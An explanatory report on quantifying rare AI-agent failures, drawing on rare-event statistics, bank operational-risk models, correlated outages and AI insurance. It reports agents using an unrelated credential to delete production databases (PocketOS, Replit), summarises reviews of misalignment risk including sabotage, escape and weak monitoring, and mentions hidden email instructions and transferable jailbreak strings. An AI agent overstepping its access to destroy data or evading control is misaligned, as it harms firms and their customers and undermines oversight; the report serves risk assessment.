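At PocketOS, the agent hit a login error and then found a powerful credential in an unrelated file. If one in a million tasks at the example firm has that combination, there is a 99% chance that a test of 10,000 tasks will miss it and a year of 10 million tasks will include it. Extrapolating from the test scores would then give the wrong answer, even if the scores fit a line closely. Using the same 3/*n* rule in reverse, the firm would need to test about 3 million tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one with that combination.

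*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods that physicists and chemists use to estimate the probability of rare events. One common method, splitting, breaks a rare event into more likely stages. An agent might first meet an error, then search for another credential, then find one, then send a delete command. Testers save the runs that reach each stage, restart many copies from there, and multiply together the proportions of runs that advance at each stage. If there are nine stages and the chance of passing each is one in ten, testers can estimate the overall probability of one in a billion without doing a billion runs. However, testers have to know what the stages are, and nobody at PocketOS knew them.

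*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise probabilities for individual rare events, which the researchers say could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. But it measures how often random inputs make a model produce a particular token (a word or part of a word), which is a very different event from an agent deleting a database. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) is closer to Jones and colleagues' work. The researchers took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each and used 30% of the 7,725 queries to model the risk in the other 70%. This test is easier than it looks, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and a random split would put paraphrases of the same request in both.

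Other developers also have difficulty estimating how often rare failures occur. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour is by simulating realistic use, but the estimates become unreliable when the behaviour is rare enough. Testers can instead search for the inputs that cause the worst behaviour. This finds failures but doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

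### Separating the failure from the harm

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to estimate the whole event at once. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The automation level runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three ratings: how much the system decides for itself, how hard it is for a person to override, and how slowly people would detect a failure. Taking the highest suits scenario B, because people can't use even a good override in time if the agent finishes in nine seconds.

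In one example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. Adding human reviewers who catch 85% of failures reduces the expected loss to $225,000, even though the model is no more accurate. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender saves a net $950,000 a month.

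These numbers are illustrative, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing the model on real incidents to future work. They call the model Bayesian because a firm could start with a prior estimate and update it as incidents accumulate, but the formula itself is ordinary conditional probability. The model assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, though they acknowledge that a highly automated firm may test less carefully.

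The split lets the example firm measure the two probabilities separately. The earlier fault tree assumed that agents wrongly try to delete the database ten times a year and that one attempt in 1,000 gets past the safeguards. The firm can count the attempts by logging the ones its systems block. A count of ten in a year is consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 a year. The firm can then stage deletion attempts in a copy of its systems. If the safeguards block all of 3,000 staged attempts, the 3/*n* rule puts the success rate below one in 1,000. With at most 18 attempts a year, the annual chance of a deletion would then be below about 2%. Automated tests could run 3,000 attempts in days, whereas the firm would need 150 years of ordinary operation without a deletion to support the same bound.

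The attempts have to differ in ways that could affect the result. If a credential can't reach the backups, all 3,000 attempts using it will fail, which doesn't show what would happen with a different credential. The testers should vary the starting point, the credentials within reach and the state of the backups, and repeat the exercise after any of these changes.

Srivastava and Sah also show how the formula can go wrong. They apply it to Knight Capital, whose trading software lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after a faulty deployment reactivated old code. They put the maximum exposure at $500 million and the chance of a failure turning into harm at 0.9, then solve for the chance of failure:

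$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, so P(F) ≈ 0.98.

They conclude that failure was nearly certain each time Knight deployed software. But $440 million is what Knight lost on one day, while the formula describes the average over many deployments. The same calculation would give a probability of zero if applied to a day with no loss. And if scenario B occurred at the example firm, the calculation would give a probability of about 100% for an event we assumed happens once a century.

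### Asking experts

When firms don't have enough data, they ask people who know the system. Structured elicitation is meant to make those judgements more reliable than a show of hands. Experts first see the same evidence and precise description of the event, such as the entry for scenario B. Each then privately gives a range and a best estimate, so that the most senior person doesn't set the answer. The experts discuss their reasons and revise their figures, and a facilitator combines the revised figures.

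Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, added a test of the experts. They also give ranges for questions whose answers the facilitator knows, and the method gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should. The example firm could ask how many login errors its agents met last month, or how many stored credentials can delete data. An expert who does well on these questions may still be poor at judging an event that has never happened at the firm, and there are few known answers about rare agent failures to use as test questions.

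The method of combining estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose three engineers put the annual probability of scenario B at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The ordinary average is 2%, for an expected loss of about $4.1 million a year. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figure, is 0.8%, or about $1.6 million. Neither average shows that the engineers differ by a factor of 50. The firm should find out why they differ before combining their estimates, because the engineer who said 5% may know about a credential that the others don't.

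Experts can also help translate test results into risks. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks for AI, and asked them to estimate probabilities. The researchers considered the approach promising but in need of improvement. A benchmark score measures what a model can do, so the experts have to judge how that ability could lead to a loss and how likely that is.

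Expert opinion carries less weight when the experts work for an organisation with a stake in the answer. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models automating research as very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, although METR (2026) agreed with it.

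### What a supplier can tell its customers

A supplier has far more data than any customer. If 300 firms like the example firm used the same agent, they would produce 3 billion actions in a year, enough to establish a bound that would take one firm 300 years. If the supplier published such counts, they would be good evidence of how often its agents attempt destructive actions, but weaker evidence of how often those attempts succeed, because that depends on each customer's credentials and backups.

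Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is among the most detailed documents a customer can read. However, its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, covers catastrophic harm, such as a model sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. It deals mostly with models that Anthropic uses internally, and it does not cover a customer losing $200 million through a clumsy mistake.

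Anthropic also gives its conclusions in words, describing risks as "low", "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". It also notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous requests. The example firm can't tell from these words whether to raise its own 1% estimate, but the gap shows that a supplier's controls may not be working as the supplier believes.

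METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

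If the rating depends on the model's limited abilities, it may not hold for a more capable model, which gives a customer another reason to reopen the register entry at each upgrade. A customer who reads only the public report may also think too highly of the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

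Giving evaluators more access doesn't always give customers more information. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Suppliers also may not know the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead.

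The example firm would do better to ask its supplier narrower questions. How many destructive commands has this agent attempted across all customers, out of how many actions, and how does the supplier detect them? Will the supplier give notice before it changes the model, and can the firm run its own staged tests on the new version first? A supplier could answer these questions without revealing how it trains its models, and a refusal would be worth recording in the risk register.

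### Whether a rough number is better than a colour

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant and critic of heat maps, has long argued that even rough probabilities are better than scores and colours. A colleague can challenge a figure of 1%, multiply it by a loss, or check it against later events, but can't do any of this with "amber" or with the green that the heat map in the previous section gave scenario B.

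The opposing worry is that once a guess like "1%" is on a slide, people tend to forget that someone made it up and treat it as a measurement. Knight's 0.98, for example, has two significant figures but no evidence behind it. A manager who wants approval for a new agent could also argue for 0.1% instead, and nobody could disprove it.

Both sides have a point, but giving a range and noting its source meets most of the second objection. Suppose the firm can say only that the annual probability of scenario B is between 0.1% and 5%, which puts the expected loss between $200,000 and $10 million a year. Many decisions don't need a more precise figure. For example, a separate backup that costs $100,000 a year and prevents nine out of ten deletions from being fatal pays for itself if the probability is above about 0.06%, or one in 1,800. The firm should therefore buy it at any probability in the range.

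Insurance that covered the whole loss for $3 million a year would be a harder choice. On expected loss alone, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 1.5%, and 1.5% falls inside the range. The firm might buy it anyway because it couldn't survive the loss. If the board wants better evidence first, 3,000 staged deletions would provide more than another year without an incident.

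## Estimating how large the loss could be: the record of bank operational-risk models

The estimated loss in the register for scenario B, in which an agent deletes the customer database and its backups, is $200 million. That figure is as much a judgement as the 1% annual probability beside it. Large banks spent years modelling similar figures for their regulators, with far more loss data than any firm has about its agents. The international body that had allowed these models still decided to scrap them.

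### How the banks' models worked

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for bank capital, which national authorities put into law. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses before the bank fails to pay its debts. Basel II, the 2004 version of the standards, added a requirement that banks hold capital against operational risk. It defined this as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events" (quoted in Shevchenko, 2009, *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*). The definition covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and trading errors, and it would cover losses from an AI agent deleting a bank's customer records.

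A bank could calculate the charge with a simple formula based on its income. It could instead use its own model under the advanced measurement approach, which US regulators required for the largest banks. The model had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of annual loss, the amount that operational losses would exceed in only one year in 1,000 on average.

Many banks used what Shevchenko calls the loss distribution approach:

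1. Sort past losses into cells by business line and type of event. Eight lines and seven types gave 56 cells.
2. For each cell, fit a distribution to the number of losses in a year.
3. Fit another distribution to the size of a single loss.
4. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each and adding them up.
5. Repeat this many thousands of times and find the total that only 0.1% of the simulated years exceed.

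Step 3 largely determines the estimate. When losses are heavy-tailed, the worst years are bad because of one enormous loss, so the 99.9th percentile of a year's total is close to the largest single loss the bank should expect in 1,000 years. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) describes this shortcut as the single-loss approximation. A bank with 500 losses a year would have 500,000 losses in 1,000 years, so it needs to estimate the size of a one-in-500,000 loss.

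### The mathematics of heavy tails

The most popular model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024) set out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. If θ is the smallest loss the model covers and α is a number called the tail index, then

chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (θ / *x*)^α.

A lower index means a heavier tail. At an index of 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare, but at an index of 1 it is ten times as rare. By the same formula, the 99.9th percentile of a single loss is θ × 1,000^(1/α). The table uses a minimum loss, θ, of $1 million.

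| Tail index | Median loss | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $10 million | $32 million | $2 million | 1 in 22,500 |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $66 million | $534 million | $11 million | 1 in 250 |
| 0.8 | $2.4 million | $316 million | $5.6 billion | Infinite | 1 in 55 |

The medians are close together, so a manager who has seen a few ordinary losses could hardly tell which row describes the firm. But the 99.9th percentile in the last row is almost 180 times that in the first.

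The average loss is infinite when the index is 1 or below because larger losses become rarer too slowly to offset their size. At an index of 2, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $1.8 million to the average, losses between $10 million and $100 million contribute $180,000, and the next range contributes $18,000, so the total settles at $2 million. At an index of 1, every such range contributes the same $2.3 million, and the model has no largest range. Below 1, each range contributes more than the one before. Nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, but in this model the sum of probability times severity has no finite value, so a firm can't use it to rank its risks.

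### What researchers measured

The best-known measurements come from a survey in which 89 banks reported more than 47,000 losses to the Basel Committee. Moscadelli pooled the losses by business line in *The modelling of operational risk*. According to Chen and Wang, the tail indices for the eight lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six were below 1. Sampling error could explain some of those six. Chen and Wang count two as significantly below 1, while Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, count three.

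*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) explores what such figures would imply for banks. Cirillo and Taleb take from it the "one loss causes ruin problem", in which a single loss can use up all of a bank's minimum capital. One business line with an infinite mean loss also makes the whole bank's mean loss infinite, regardless of the other lines.

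De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, analysed six of the 89 banks separately. Their simpler fits also implied infinite means for many business lines, which they considered implausible. After they corrected for a known small-sample bias, the tail indices for the six banks ranged from about 1.2 to 2.0, so all the means were finite. Pooling banks of very different sizes may therefore have made the tail look heavier than it is at any one bank.

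Studies of cyber losses, which are closer to scenario B, have found even heavier tails. Chen and Wang cite work by Martin Eling and colleagues that puts the index between 0.6 and 0.7. They also cite a study of IT projects in which the index for cost overruns could be 1 or lower.

### Why the data could not settle the figure

Three years of records have a 0.3% chance of including a one-in-1,000 year. One year of data from 89 similar banks would have only about an 8.5% chance of including one, even if the banks' losses were independent. Banks therefore had to extrapolate from smaller losses, and their estimates depended heavily on the tail index.

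The Hill method, a common way to estimate the index, uses only the largest losses. The analyst divides each loss by a threshold, averages the natural logarithms of the results, and divides one by that average. Suppose a firm has had five losses above $1 million: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The estimated index is 0.88, which implies an infinite mean and a 99.9th percentile of $2.5 billion. If the $20 million loss had happened a month before the records began, the other four would give an index of 1.5, a finite mean and a 99.9th percentile of $100 million.

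More data narrows the estimate slowly. With 100 losses above the threshold and an estimated index of 1.0, the 95% range for the true index would still be about 0.8 to 1.2, so the 99.9th percentile could be anywhere from about $316 million to $5.6 billion.

The same problem affected real banks. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues calculate that a bank with $100 billion in assets and 500 losses a year above $10,000 would need $5 billion in capital if its tail index were 1. The single-loss approximation gives about $800 million at 1.16, the lowest index they estimated for the six banks, and $7 million at about 2.0, the highest. With one year of data, they couldn't rule out a light tail.

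Banks tried to fill the gap with losses from other institutions and with scenarios, in which staff estimate the cost of events that have not happened. Outside losses show what is possible. Cirillo and Taleb list a $225 million loss at Bank of America from systems integration failures, slightly more than the assumed cost of scenario B. But large losses are more likely to become public than small ones, so a public database can make the tail look heavier than it is. It is also unclear how to scale a huge bank's loss to a small bank. Scenarios can cover events missing from every database, but the capital figure then depends on opinion. Shevchenko suggests a Bayesian method for combining expert judgement with loss data.

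These additions may have changed the results considerably. Using only internal data, De Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated that the typical bank needed operational-risk capital equal to 5 to 9% of its minimum capital requirement. Most banks, whose models tended to include external data and scenarios, were allocating 12 to 15%. The researchers called the two ranges consistent, but they used that term for any results within a factor of ten of each other.

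In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the data they had. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the rules.

### Why the Basel Committee gave up on the models

In *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, the trade publication Risk.net quotes the committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, as saying that views on the advanced approach "largely converge". The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) then proposed removing that approach. The committee objected that it was complex and that modelling practices varied widely, which made banks' results hard to compare and had eroded confidence in their capital ratios.

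Banks also had a reason to prefer low estimates, because a lower estimate meant holding less capital. *2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise results released*, also from Risk.net, reports that the typical bank using the advanced approach held operational-risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, compared with the 15% required by the simplest formula. Yet the banks with models reported more losses above €100,000 than other banks, even after adjusting for size. They were more complex and probably recorded their losses more thoroughly, so this doesn't prove that they manipulated the models. Still, a firm should be wary of letting the department that wants a new agent choose the tail index.

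In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) argued for standardising banks' internal models rather than replacing them. They criticised the proposed replacement as unstable and insensitive to risk.

### What replaced them

The committee adopted the final version of the replacement in December 2017. The calculation starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based on its income and expenses. The basic charge is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above €30 billion. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion would have a basic charge of €270 million.

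The standard then multiplies this charge by

ln(e − 1 + (*L* / *B*)^0.8),

where *B* is the basic charge and *L* is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. If the bank in the example lost an average of €18 million a year, *L* would also be €270 million and the multiplier would be 1. One extra loss of €180 million would double the average and raise the charge by 24%, or about €65 million. The bank would have to hold the extra capital only after the disaster.

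National authorities may fix the multiplier at 1, so that past losses have no effect. The European Union did so in the version it has applied since 1 January 2025. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority made the same choice and set 1 January 2027 as the start date for its rules.

In the United States, the advanced approach was still in the rules in early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), published in March, describes a plan to remove it. The OCC describes the proposed replacement as a standardised requirement based on a bank's business volume. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that risk-weighted assets for operational risk would be 12.5 times the basic charge. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, required capital would equal the charge, with no adjustment for past losses. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026)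 reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote in December.

The new method sets a bank's buffer without estimating the loss from any particular disaster. Two banks of the same size would face the same basic charge even if only one let its agents delete backups. A regulator may accept that in exchange for consistency, but the example firm needs to know which of its own systems could ruin it. Supervisors can still ask banks to assess their rare losses separately from the standard charge.

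### Can a firm lose more than it is worth?

Cirillo and Taleb argue that a company's mean loss cannot be infinite, because no loss can destroy more than the company's entire value. If a bank is worth $10 billion, a $15 billion loss ruins it just as a $10 billion loss would. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the tail as if losses had no limit, then transform the result so that no loss exceeds the bank's value, which always gives a finite mean.

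The average can still be very large when losses are capped at the bank's value. For the trading and sales business line, Cirillo and Taleb calculated the average of the worst 1% of losses, assuming a bank worth 100 billion. It was almost nine times the median of those losses, which was the figure Moscadelli had used. The average depends on the cap, but not very strongly. For corporate finance, halving the bank's assumed value lowered the average by 13%.

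The cap also doesn't make the average of past losses reliable. In one test, Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 losses from a capped distribution whose true average was 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, about 40% too low.

Their argument is correct for the owners' losses, but others must bear the rest. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that they leave out losses that spread beyond the bank. If the $150 million the example firm can absorb is all that its owners have to lose, the other $50 million in scenario B would fall on lenders, suppliers, customers with claims, or whoever rescued the firm. Customers who lost their records would also suffer harm that does not appear in the firm's accounts.

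When losses have a heavy tail, outsiders can bear most of the harm. If losses follow the last row of the earlier table, with an index of 0.8, and no loss can exceed $15 billion, the average loss is about $30 million. The owners bear about $10 million of that, and outsiders bear the other $20 million.

A capped figure can also lead to bad decisions about controls. If a faster recovery plan cut the cost of scenario B from $200 million to $160 million, the firm's creditors would save $40 million, but its owners would save nothing, because either loss would wipe them out. The register should therefore record the full loss and separately note how much the firm could pay.

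### Loss-exceedance curves

A single severity figure also doesn't show how much the loss could vary. A loss-exceedance curve does, by giving the annual probability of losing more than any given amount. Insurers use these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and a firm can produce one with the same simulation that banks used. The banks' capital figure was a single point on such a curve, far into the tail, where they had no data.

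Suppose the firm's engineers keep the 1% annual probability of a deletion but replace the fixed $200 million loss with a range whose middle value is $200 million. They also consider adding a separate backup that works nine times out of ten and, when it works, keeps the cost of a deletion under $10 million. The probabilities below are invented.

| Loss greater than | Annual chance without the separate backup | Annual chance with it |
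|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| $50 million | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| $150 million | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| $500 million | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.005% |

If staff rated the worst outcome on the original heat map, scenario B would get a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 with or without the backup. The curve shows that the backup cuts the annual chance of a fatal loss from one in 167 to one in 1,667 but does nothing to prevent small losses, which the firm can afford.

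The area under the curve is the expected annual loss. If no loss can exceed $2 billion, the part of the curve above $1 billion adds at most $500,000 a year. If the tail has an index of 0.8 and no cap, the expected loss is infinite, but the chance of losing more than $150 million is still 0.6%. The board can therefore use the curve even when nobody knows how far the tail extends.

The firm could show how uncertain the curve is by drawing a high and a low version and marking which points come from data. At the example firm, none of the points for scenario B would come from data.

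### What data exist for agents

Firms that use agents have no loss data comparable to the banks' 47,000 losses. Public incident databases rely largely on news reports and rarely give the cost in money. The deletions at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club are too few to estimate a tail index.

The nearest substitutes are losses from other software failures, such as Bank of America's $225 million or Knight Capital's $440 million. These show that $200 million is a realistic figure for a large firm. Borrowing a tail index from cyber losses is riskier. At an index of 0.65, the middle of the range for those losses, the 99.9th percentile of losses above $1 million would be $41 billion, which is useless as a budget because the example firm could never pay it. The cyber studies are more useful as a warning against relying on an average of past losses.

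Agent losses may also be harder to model than bank losses. A bank can still learn something about its current risks from frauds and lawsuits that happened several years ago, but a company may learn little about a new AI model from a loss caused by the model it replaced.

The example firm also has some advantages over the banks. It only needs to choose its own controls, whereas the Basel Committee needed figures it could compare across many banks. The firm can also limit some losses directly, which banks could not do with court awards. If its payment system blocks refunds beyond a total of $100,000 a day, the firm knows the most it could pay out in refunds each day without estimating a tail index.

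The firm can start collecting better data now. The banks in the Basel survey reported each loss above €10,000 by business line and type of event, and many banks share anonymous loss records through the industry association ORX. The firm could record each agent loss above a similar threshold, along with the model version and the permissions involved. It could also estimate what each blocked deletion attempt in its logs would have cost. Those estimates would be rough but would give the firm some evidence about large losses before it suffered one.

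## Failures that hit many agents or firms at once, and whether insurance covers them

A risk register doesn't show which risks would happen together, so it can leave out a loss the firm wouldn't survive even if every row is correct.

Suppose the example firm has 20 business units that each run their own agents. Each unit has a 1% chance a year of an agent failure that costs $10 million. The register has 20 identical rows, with a total expected loss of 20 × 1% × $10 million, or $2 million a year.

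If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* units fail in a year is

C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from 20. Adding this up from five units to 20 gives about 1 in 730,000.

Now suppose half of each unit's risk comes from a model that all 20 share. Each year the model has a 0.5% chance of failing, which makes every unit fail. Each unit also has a 0.5% chance of failing by itself.

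| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each row in the register | 1%, $10 million | 1%, $10 million |
| Total expected loss per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 82% | 90% |
| Chance that five or more units fail | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 200 |

If all 20 fail, the firm loses $200 million, $50 million more than it can absorb. Yet each row scores at most 4 on the firm's original heat map, which is green. Each row also shows a loss of only $10 million, so none reaches the $75 million threshold for informing the board.

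The firm's past losses would also be misleading, because the shared model puts it in more danger but makes a clean record more likely. With the shared model, the firm has a 35% chance of going ten years without a failure, compared with 13% if the failures are independent.

These results depend on how far a fault spreads. If a shared fault appeared once a century and each of the 20 units had a 50% chance of escaping it, the typical fault would cost $100 million, and the annual chance of a fatal loss would be below 1 in 15,000. The results depend less on the exact share of the risk that the units have in common. Even if only a tenth of the risk were shared, all 20 units would fail together about once in 1,000 years.

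The firm can correct the register by adding a row for a failure of the model that all 20 units use, with a probability of 0.5% and a loss of $200 million. It should then lower each unit's own probability to 0.5% to avoid counting the same losses twice. The total expected loss is still $2 million, but the new row is well above the board threshold.

### What agents have in common

Writing such rows requires a list of what the agents share, most obviously the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so benefits if firms worry about these risks.

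Agents that run on the same model also receive the same updates. In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. A firm using that model in 20 business units would have had the same new fault in all of them.

Agents that run on different models can still share a supplier. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, that affected every agent on the platform and could have leaked customer records. Three companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents depend on.

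A malicious input can also make many agents fail at once. A hidden instruction in an email that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others. Researchers have demonstrated instructions that spread from agent to agent by themselves, but Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from such an attack. Developers rebuild much of the software every few months, which helps because they can repair flaws quickly.

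Using a second supplier reduces some of this risk. According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications keep another company's model ready in case their main one goes down. A backup works well in an outage, which everyone notices, but less well when the main model keeps running and makes bad decisions.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of small public models also worked on several companies'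 commercial chatbots, though much less often on some than on others.

These experiments show that a firm shouldn't multiply two models' failure rates as if the models were independent. They used test questions and chatbots, so they don't measure how often two agents would delete the same database.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Two failures of ordinary software show how quickly a shared cause can spread. Both began with an update that customers' computers trusted.

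In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread through the networks of multinational companies and wiped their computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at up to $300 million.

Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a group of Maersk IT executives had warned about part of the danger: outdated systems and a network with too few internal barriers. Maersk approved and funded a redesign the year before the attack, but senior IT managers' bonuses didn't depend on it, and they didn't carry it out. By the standard set at the start of this report, Maersk had described the risk but not represented it, because the description didn't change what the company did.

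Maersk's backups had the same weakness as the 20-unit register. The company kept about 150 copies of the data that controlled access to its network, on servers around the world, so that any one could replace another. Nobody had planned for losing them all at once. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the server.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of that loss. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million.

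Delta had warned investors in general terms that technology failures could disrupt its flights. The warning didn't say that one security supplier could cause thousands of computers to fail on the same morning. But companies publish such warnings largely for legal protection, and Delta's internal risk register may have been more specific.

The CrowdStrike outage was mild in some ways. The computers stopped working, so everyone knew at once, and the data on them survived. If a faulty update led agents at thousands of firms to delete records, many of those firms might be unable to recover them.

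### Why a thousand losses are harder to insure than one

An insurer's customer list, like a firm's risk register, may not show that many losses share a cause. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million loss. It should expect $100 million in claims a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million would cover every claim in all but one or two years in 1,000. If half of each firm's risk comes from an AI model they all use, there is a 1-in-200 chance each year that all 1,000 firms will claim at once, for a total of $10 billion.

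People who argue that failures hitting many firms at once are hard to insure often cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who spoke to the Financial Times in November 2025. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises him as saying that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but can't readily price a supplier's mistake that hits many. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

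Kalinich was giving an experienced broker's judgement, and neither account includes a supporting calculation. The total cost of the losses also matters more than their number. Trout and many co-authors, including Kalinich, think catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay. By that measure, insurers might be able to cover a thousand losses of $10 million each, or $10 billion in total. They could not cover a thousand losses the size of scenario B, in which an agent deletes the customer database and its backups, because the total would be $200 billion.

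### The new exclusions

Most policies that firms hold today neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies in March 2026. Insurers have begun to remove silent cover.

In January 2026, Verisk, a US company whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording, introduced three endorsements, or amendments, that insurers can add to their policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, an association of US insurance agents, describes them.

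| Endorsement | Policy it changes | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some copyright claims. The forms define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", which would include an agent built on a language model.

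These endorsements would make little difference to scenario B. General liability insurance pays for harm to other people and their property, and the standard policy already states that electronic data is not tangible property. The example firm would have to claim most of its loss under a cyber or professional policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now. But many cyber insurers treat AI as an extension of familiar dangers such as break-ins and fraud, and there is no break-in when the firm's own agent deletes its database.

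A firm's survival could depend on how its insurance policy is worded. CSIS reports that security officers have been advised to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may refuse to pay for losses caused by an agent. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agents. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies.

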